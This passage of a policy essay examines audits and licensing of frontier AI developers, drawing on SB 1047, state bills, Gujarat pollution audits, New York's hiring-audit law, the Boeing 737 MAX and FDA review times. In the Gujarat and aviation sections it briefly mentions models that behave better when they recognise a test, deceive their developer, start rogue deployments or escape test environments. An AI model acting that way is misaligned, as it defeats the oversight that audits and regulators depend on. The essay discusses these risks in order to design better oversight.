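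As Desai notes, two companies could therefore both keep the promise with assessments of very different rigour. One might give a dozen specialists six months and full access, while another pays for a week's review of its paperwork. Faisal reports that the task force will communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group Microsoft helped found. The Forum could agree common terms for auditors, but it has no power to impose them.

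### California's vetoed audit clause

The signatories conceded that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law. California's legislature had already passed a much more demanding version, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, exactly two years before Trump and the companies signed the accord.

SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost above $100 million. From 2026, each developer would have had to hire a third-party auditor every year to check whether it met the bill's safety requirements. These included writing and following a safety protocol, being able to shut the model down completely, and not releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. A state agency would have written binding rules for the audits.

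| | White House accord | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| What does the auditor check? | Whether the company's controls work as the company intended | Whether the developer obeyed the law's safety requirements |
| How often? | Not stated | Every year |
| What may the auditor see? | Not stated | Unredacted material, as far as the audit needs it |
| Who sees the report? | A committee of the company's board | The public, with redactions, and the attorney general in full on request |
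| Who can act on it? | The company | The attorney general, in court |

The auditor's report would have had to identify any breaches, recommend improvements and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had real authority. The lead auditor would have signed it, and the bill prohibited auditors from knowingly misrepresenting anything material. A developer could have redacted trade secrets from the public version but not withheld them from the attorney general.

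When Newsom vetoed the bill, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security if smaller, specialised ones proved just as dangerous. He did not single out the audit clause. His complaint about coverage is reasonable, but a narrow audit requirement is not obviously worse than having no requirement.

### Audit bills since the veto

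California legislators removed a yearly audit requirement from SB 53, and New York legislators removed one from the RAISE Act before passing it in June 2025.

Two similar bills of 2025, House Bill 3506 in Illinois and House Bill 4668 in Michigan, would have required large developers to hire an auditor every year to check whether they were following their own safety protocols. Neither became law that year. Michigan's bill would also have required the auditor to report any part of the protocol too vague to check, which would have discouraged developers from writing vague protocols.

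Illinois has since adopted a frontier AI law. Neither California's law nor New York's requires an audit, so the FRONTIER Act's ban on new state audit requirements may be aimed at Illinois.

These bills mostly required compliance audits, in which the auditor checks whether the company did what it said it would do but does not decide whether the plan was good enough. SB 1047 went further by including a safety requirement that the developer had not written. An auditor under SB 1047 would have had to judge what counted as an unreasonable risk, which is much harder than checking whether the company ran a test on the promised date.

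### Private auditors with government approval

A government that lacks the staff to carry out audits can approve private firms to do them. In 2023, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. A government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a limit on a particular risk, and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to buy regulation from one of these firms but could choose which. The firms would compete to find cheaper and better methods, which might let them keep up with the technology more easily than a government department could.

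Regulators could compete on leniency, because a developer choosing its own regulator has every reason to pick the most relaxed one. Hadfield and Clark propose that the government regulate the regulators and withdraw the licence of any that fails to deliver the required outcomes. This works well when bad outcomes are frequent enough to measure, but badly for catastrophes, since a lax regulator could have a perfect record until one happened.

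SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in California in 2025, would have created a voluntary certification scheme. The attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI developers, and the original bill gave certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and damage. The bill did not become law that year. The legal defence was a stronger incentive than avoiding a small fine, because a large company might pay a great deal to limit its liability. But the scheme would have been a bad deal for victims if certificates were easy to get, and developers that did not want to be examined could have chosen not to seek one.

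The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers are closer to a real mandate, because the largest developers would have to use them.

### How much assurance an audit gives

In these proposals, "audit" refers to very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels to distinguish them. Audits at the lowest level are time-limited. At higher levels, auditors have more access, stay longer and rely less on what the company tells them. At the highest level, they would check continuously, using methods that should work even if the company tried to deceive them. Governments would want roughly this level of assurance before relying on audits to verify a treaty.

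Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline for frontier developers generally and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. METR's current arrangement at Anthropic is probably closer to the second level than the first.

A scale like this would improve the accord with almost no added burden. If each company had to state its auditor's level, customers could tell a week-long review of paperwork from a thorough investigation. Legislators could also require a level by law and raise it as methods improved, without describing the methods.

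### The case for making audits compulsory

Supporters of compulsory audits point out that much of the best evidence about a model's safety is confidential for good reasons. Brundage and colleagues therefore argue that publishing more documents cannot close the gap between what developers know and what the public knows. An auditor can read the confidential evidence and report whether developers' public claims are true. METR did this when it said that Anthropic might already have crossed its threshold for automated research.

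They also want audits to cover companies that would never volunteer, so that careful companies do not bear the cost alone.

Another argument for audits is commercial. Hospitals, banks and governments that buy AI cannot examine a model's safeguards themselves, and uncertainty may put them off a safe product or leave them exposed to a dangerous one. Desai similarly argues that executives choosing suppliers need to know what an assessor examined and what it left out.

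Finally, audits would make other laws easier to enforce. In the earlier example based on the EU's maximum fine, a developer does better to comply once the chance of that fine is above about 27%. Suppose that a yearly audit has a 30% chance of finding a certain breach in the company's records, and that the regulator imposes the maximum fine for every breach the auditor finds. The chance that the developer pays within two years is

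1 − 0.7² = 51%,

well above the break-even point. This assumes that the second audit is as likely as the first to catch what the first one missed. An auditor that overlooks something once may well overlook it again, which is a reason to change auditors every few years. The same audit would achieve much less in California, because the fines there are so small.

### Four objections

One practical objection is that there are not enough qualified auditors. The work needs people who understand how models behave and how attackers use them, and AI companies can pay such people far more than a non-profit can. Desai adds that an audit needs people experienced in evaluating governance and internal controls, and that neither group is automatically qualified to assess an entire AI system.

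The numbers are less daunting than this suggests, because auditors would examine a few developers and not every product built on their models. METR has six researchers at Anthropic. A team of that size at each of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index would come to

9 × 6 = 54 people.

Fifty-four specialists are hard to find by the end of December, but not over several years, and the draft of SB 53 gave the profession until 2030. Unlike voluntary reviews, a legal requirement would also create demand that investors and universities could plan for. Quality remains a concern, because a sudden mandate might attract firms that know how to produce a report but not how to test a model.

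The objection that auditors have no settled standard is harder to answer. Ajeya Cotra gives a similar reason for calling talk of audits premature. Martin and Kelly (2026) are more hopeful, arguing in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that developers can work under constraints that outsiders can verify and independently audit.

Both positions are right about different questions. Auditors can already establish whether a company ran the tests it promised, had its monitor switched on and reported the results truthfully. A compliance audit should quickly catch problems like the missing risk tiers in OpenAI's public reports. Whether the tests are good enough to show that a model is safe is a scientific question, and a law cannot settle it by requiring an auditor's approval. A sensible mandate would begin with compliance and require auditors to state what they could not judge.

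The assurance industry is already building standards for easier problems. Desai describes a joint offering from the company AIUC and the AICPA, the American accountants' association. It combines an established way of examining a firm's controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Frequent retesting suits a technology that changes this fast. But a regulator would learn little from a customer service agent's certificate about whether an unreleased frontier model could start a rogue deployment.

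Developers also worry about confidentiality. Each additional person with access to a company's training methods or weights is someone a rival or a foreign intelligence service might recruit. A compulsory audit increases this risk because the company cannot refuse an auditor it distrusts.

Supporters can reply that voluntary reviews already have workable arrangements. Auditors can work on the company's premises with its equipment, and they rarely need a copy of the weights. SB 1047 would have required developers to publish a redacted report and show the full one to the attorney general, which is better than the terms METR accepted for its November assessment. The state would have another secret to protect, but an official who read the full report would know whether the redactions were honest.

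The last objection is that an auditor will be reluctant to upset the company that chooses and pays it. Desai gives the example of a developer that agrees a narrow scope with a friendly firm, gets a favourable report and lets customers mistake it for a broader endorsement. She proposes minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of commercial relationships before the work begins, published methods and independent checks on audit quality.

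These are good proposals, but Desai has a commercial interest in them. She is the chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and she discloses this. Her firm would gain customers if audits became compulsory and face fewer competitors if the law required accreditation. A strict accreditation rule could exclude a group like METR, which has no background in conventional auditing but has produced the most informative reviews so far. Brundage has less of a commercial interest because he runs a non-profit that campaigns for frontier audits but does not sell them, though he also has reasons to want the field to grow.

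An auditor that discloses its fee still has a reason to please the developer, because it wants to be hired again next year. A regulator could remove much of this incentive by choosing the auditor itself and billing the developer. New York's new AI office will charge large developers for its running costs, and the state could collect audit fees the same way.

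## Audits and licences in other industries

Regulators in other fields have tried some of these arrangements, including audits in which the company neither chooses nor pays the auditor. Researchers tested such audits on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, and their experiment provides better evidence than any yet available for frontier AI. New York City's audits of hiring software and the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX are less clear-cut cases, but there is a public record of how a requirement failed in each. How much of this experience applies to AI developers depends largely on four features.

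| | Gujarat's factories | New York's hiring tools | Airliners | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone measure the harm? | Yes, as pollutant concentrations | Partly, by comparing selection rates | Yes, as deaths and accidents | Rarely; the worst harms have not happened |
| Is there a settled standard? | A legal limit for each pollutant | A set calculation without a pass mark | Detailed safety rules | No |
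| Are there many similar firms? | Yes | Yes | Few makers, but many near-identical aircraft | No |
| Are there years of data? | Yes, from inspections | Very little | Decades | Months |

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Gujarat's High Court set up the state's standard system of pollution audits in 1996. Factories likely to pollute heavily had to submit an audit every year. Each factory hired and paid an auditor, who visited in three seasons to measure pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, then reported to the factory and the state regulator.

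Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for a false report. A factory that submitted no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity. Despite these rules, many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while the work cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the area.

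Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 for the new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
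2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

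Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also re-checked a sample of factories under the old rules, so they could compare auditors' reports with actual pollution in each group.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors reported as within the limit | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings within the limit on re-checking | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Gap | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

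The new rules therefore cut false reports of compliance by 23.4 of the 28.8 points, or about 81%. In the old reports, auditors put soot and dust from boilers at between 75% and 100% of the legal limit for 73% of factories, but the re-checks found only 19% in that range. A reading slightly under the limit satisfied the client and was unlikely to attract attention.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year and reported more honestly under the new ones. This is strong evidence that incentives, rather than a shortage of honest auditors, caused the problem.

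Factories under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary). Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance.

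The way the regulator punished violations probably explains this pattern. When its own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the factory's power in over 70% of cases. For readings less than one and a half times the limit, it did so in under 10%. Honest audits raised every factory's chance of detection, but only the worst polluters were likely to face a serious penalty. For the others, F in the compliance formula was close to zero, so a higher p did little.

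Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of about $7,300, though they call these figures tentative. They tested the four changes as a package, so they could not tell how well random assignment, for example, would work without re-checks. The experiment lasted only two years, and re-checkers might start colluding with auditors over a longer period. Under each set of rules, about three in ten factories submitted no audit.

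AI audits can have almost the same conflict of interest. A developer that chooses its assessor and can end the arrangement has much the same power over it as a Gujarati factory had over its auditor, even if the developer pays the assessor nothing. Re-checks could also be used for AI, and might work better there because a second team can run the same tests on exactly the same model. A factory's emissions vary from day to day, so two honest readings can differ. Factories also knew when their auditor was coming and could run their filters that day, much as a model may behave better when it recognises a test. The closest AI equivalent to an unannounced visit is probably inspecting the logs of a model's ordinary work.

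An auditor who measures soot can compare the reading with a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, but in AI there is no agreed number for how willing a model is to deceive its developer. If two teams disagreed about that, a regulator might not be able to tell which was right. The bonus for accuracy requires a true value to compare with, so it would work well for simple matters, such as whether a monitor was running, but badly for the ones that worry people most.

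Random assignment is also harder with so few firms. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, and most could do the same job. Assessors of frontier models tend to specialise, and each needs months to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex fields such as financial auditing, where getting to know a client is expensive. An AI regulator could do the same by appointing an assessor for perhaps three years and then replacing it. The company still could not dismiss an auditor whose report it disliked, which is the most important part of the reform.

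### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to software that employers use to screen or rank people for jobs and promotions. Since 5 July 2023, employers that use such software have had to get it independently audited every year for racial and sex bias, publish the results and tell applicants about the software. New York was the first place in the world to require bias audits of such commercial software.

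The central calculation is simple:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group.

If a tool passes 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 21 ÷ 30 = 0.7. Auditors flag anything under 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, according to AI Audits USA. The city requires the audit but does not require an employer to stop using a tool that scores badly.

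Few employers published audits or notices to applicants. In September 2023, two months after enforcement began, Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* could identify only five companies' results. In a larger search that followed, described in *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites and job listings of 391 employers. They found that 18 employers (about 4.6%) had posted an audit report and 13 (3.3%) had posted a notice to applicants.

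The evidence does not show that the roughly 95% of employers that published nothing were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces a human decision, and the city's rules interpret that narrowly. A tool qualifies only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer can decide that its recruiters give more weight to something else, publish nothing, and tell nobody how it reached that decision. An employer with no such tool also publishes nothing. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether an employer that publishes nothing is obeying the law, has found a reason to consider itself exempt, or is ignoring the law. The researchers called this "null compliance".

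In December 2025, state auditors judged the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's enforcement of the city's AI hiring law "ineffective", as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025. The department had reviewed 32 companies and flagged one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 possible breaches at the same companies. The department had particular trouble when an employer disclosed nothing, according to a state comptroller's newsletter republished by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). It also handled complaints badly, though many applicants could not have complained because they did not know that software had screened them.

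These figures allow a rough estimate of what an employer risked. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) puts the fines at $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. At the top rate, one breach lasting a year would cost

$1,500 × 365 = $547,500.

If the department spots one breach in 17, the expected fine falls to about $32,000. This estimate is too high because it assumes that the department examines the company and imposes the maximum fine. An employer has to weigh the expected fine against the price of an audit and the chance that a poor published ratio will help a rejected applicant who sues. For many employers, publishing nothing was probably cheaper.

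The city has promised to adopt most of the state's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Better enforcement might still do little for applicants. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, researchers from Cornell University, the Data & Society institute and Consumer Reports found that job seekers could not be expected to find or use the notices and audits. Applicants who need a job also can't easily turn one down because of an employer's poor impact ratio.

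Frontier AI is easier to oversee in this respect because regulators already know who most of the developers are. A compute threshold is also harder to dispute than a phrase like "substantially assists". New York State's RAISE Act will require large developers to register, which gives officials the list that the city never had. Officials can then identify a missing document as a breach.

Developers still have discretion one step later, though, when they decide whether a rule applies to them. A European developer can argue that its model is "similarly safe" to an older one and skip the external evaluation. A Californian developer makes the first judgement about whether an incident meets the state's definition of critical. The lesson from New York is that a company should have to file a decision that a rule does not apply to it, with reasons, so that an official can disagree. This would be a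 very small burden and would provide a statement someone can check where there would otherwise be none.

Unlike AI audits, the hiring audits have a clear measure, the impact ratio, which comes out the same for anyone who computes it from the data. Yet even with that advantage and many employers to learn from, the law produced little information in its first two years, so a clear measure is not enough to make audits informative.

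### The Boeing 737 MAX

Airliners need a certificate similar to the licence that some people want for AI. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify the design of a new American airliner before anyone may sell or fly it. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft then crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

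The FAA has too few staff to check every part of an aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to check on its behalf. They represent the government while staying on the company's payroll. The FAA has done this for more than 50 years, and regulators around the world do something similar, because the manufacturer's engineers know the product best. The FAA was supposed to delegate well-understood, low-risk work and keep anything new or critical to safety for itself.

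The FAA delegated more of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing as the work went on. It delegated 28 of 87 tasks (32%) in 2013, and 79 of 91 (87%) by November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report after an 18-month investigation. The delegated work included plans covering the software at the centre of both crashes, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

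That software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. MCAS compensated by pushing the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on one of the two sensors that measured the angle of the aircraft to the oncoming air. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down until the pilots lost control.

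People at Boeing had known about parts of this danger for years:

- In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and considered the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Four of the employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency.
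- In June 2013, Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. One of the authorised employees agreed to the plan.
- In December 2015, another authorised employee asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing went on to deliver the aircraft with that design.
- In March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speeds. Hours later, the FAA agreed to Boeing's request to take MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash.

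Much of this broke no rule. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure notes that Boeing did not have to tell the FAA about the test pilot's slow response. The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, reports that the agency had relied on Boeing to point out the significant changes to the aircraft, and that Boeing had not listed MCAS among them. Boeing also did not submit certification documents on its changes to MCAS, according to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021).

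In an internal Boeing survey from November 2016, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had experienced "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Some authorised employees raised the right concerns with colleagues at Boeing but not with the FAA. FAA managers also sometimes overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favour.

Fines had not deterred Boeing much either. In a settlement that took effect in 2016, it paid $12 million over earlier safety and quality failures and faced up to $24 million more if it did not improve. Its gross profit in 2018 was nearly $20 billion, or about $55 million a day, so the full $36 million equalled about 16 hours of gross profit. California's largest fine for a single violation is similarly small for a large AI developer.

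#### After the crashes

The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash. China, the European Union, Canada and others had already done so, though their regulators had less power over Boeing and less at stake. The FAA's grounding lasted 20 months, according to NBC Bay Area.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on 27 December 2020, according to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Manufacturers now have to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, and the agency has more say over which of their employees may act on its behalf. The FAA also accepted all 14 recommendations from the Department of Transportation's inspector general, but set most of its deadlines between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025. The inspector general's office still lists two as open. One is to update the rule for certifying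 changed versions of existing aircraft. That rule was central to the MAX, the twelfth new version of a design from 1967.

That problem applies especially to AI, where developers also build new models on old ones and have a reason to call a change minor, because minor changes get less scrutiny. European developers can do this openly through the "similarly safe" exception. A regulator should therefore be suspicious when a company describes a new ability as an extension of an old one, and should decide for itself what counts as new.

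An AI regulator would also know less than the companies it oversees, and would depend on developers' engineers at least as much as the FAA depended on Boeing's. It could copy the FAA and authorise some of those engineers to act for it, but the MAX is a strong argument for using outsiders with a company pass, like METR's researchers at Anthropic, and requiring them to report to the government. An outsider with access to Boeing's test records could have found the 10-second result, but might also have missed its importance among thousands of others.

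American airlines had one passenger death from 2010 to 2018, on more than 10 million flights a year, while manufacturers did most of their own certification work. Delegating that work was clearly compatible with very safe flying, although aviation's safety record does not carry over to frontier AI. The mistake on the Boeing 737 MAX was to delegate certification of a new and dangerous system that hardly anyone outside Boeing understood.

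The same record made the mistake visible, because crashes were so rare that two in five months involving a nearly new aircraft were an obvious warning. Investigators could recover the wreckage, trace the cause and ground every aircraft of that type. AI has no comparable baseline. Nobody knows how many escapes from a test environment would be normal for a well-run developer, so a regulator cannot easily tell an unlucky company from a careless one. Reports of incidents that hurt nobody are worth collecting because they would help to build that baseline.

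### The cost of delay in drug approval

The MAX shows the harm from approving a product too easily. Approving one too slowly also does harm, which is harder to see because the people who would have benefited rarely know it. The best measurements of that harm come from drug regulation.

American companies cannot sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, and by the early 1990s the agency was notoriously slow, partly for lack of staff. Under a law of 1992, drug companies began paying fees, the agency spent the money on more reviewers, and it undertook to meet deadlines. Reviews became much faster. Philipson, Berndt, Gottschalk and Sun (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that the earlier access to medicines was worth the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Against this they set the harm from drugs that the agency approved under the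 faster system and later withdrew as unsafe, which they put at no more than about 56,000 years. Even the lowest estimate of the gain is therefore

140,000 ÷ 56,000 = 2.5 times the highest estimate of the loss.

The life-years are a conversion from estimated economic value, not a count of patients who survived, so the exact figures deserve some caution. They also do not show that America should drop drug approval, since the agency still had to approve every medicine. The main change was in how long companies waited for a decision, and the gain came largely from paying for enough staff to make one.

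Deadlines can also cause harm. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to run into safety problems later, though the FDA disputed this. A reviewer with two days left plausibly asks fewer questions. This is a concern for any AI licensing law that sets a deadline, particularly if the regulator has very few staff.

For AI, the trade-off can be written in the same terms. A review is worth its delay when

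B × d < q × L,

where B is the public benefit of having the model for a day, d is the number of days the review takes, L is the cost of a disaster, and q is how much the review lowers the chance of one. Suppose, purely for illustration, that B is $100 million and L is $1 trillion. A 30-day review costs $3 billion in lost benefits, so it has to lower the chance of disaster by at least 0.3 percentage points. A 13-day review, as long as the public wait for GPT-5.6, has to lower it by only 0.13 points.

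Drug regulators can estimate both sides of this sum fairly well. Clinical trials show what a medicine does for patients, and later records show whom it harms. An AI regulator would have to guess at q, and the quality of its guess would depend on its tests. The stakes are also less even than with most drugs, because a bad medicine mainly harms the people who take it, and the agency can withdraw it. A model that helped someone start an epidemic would harm people who had never used it, and nobody could recall its weights once they were public. That justifies a longer wait for the few models that might be this dangerous, and a short wait or none for the rest.

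Hiring more reviewers is the only improvement that helps whatever the true value of q. If a larger staff could run an equally strict test in 13 days instead of 30, then on these figures the public would gain 17 × $100 million = $1.7 billion per model.
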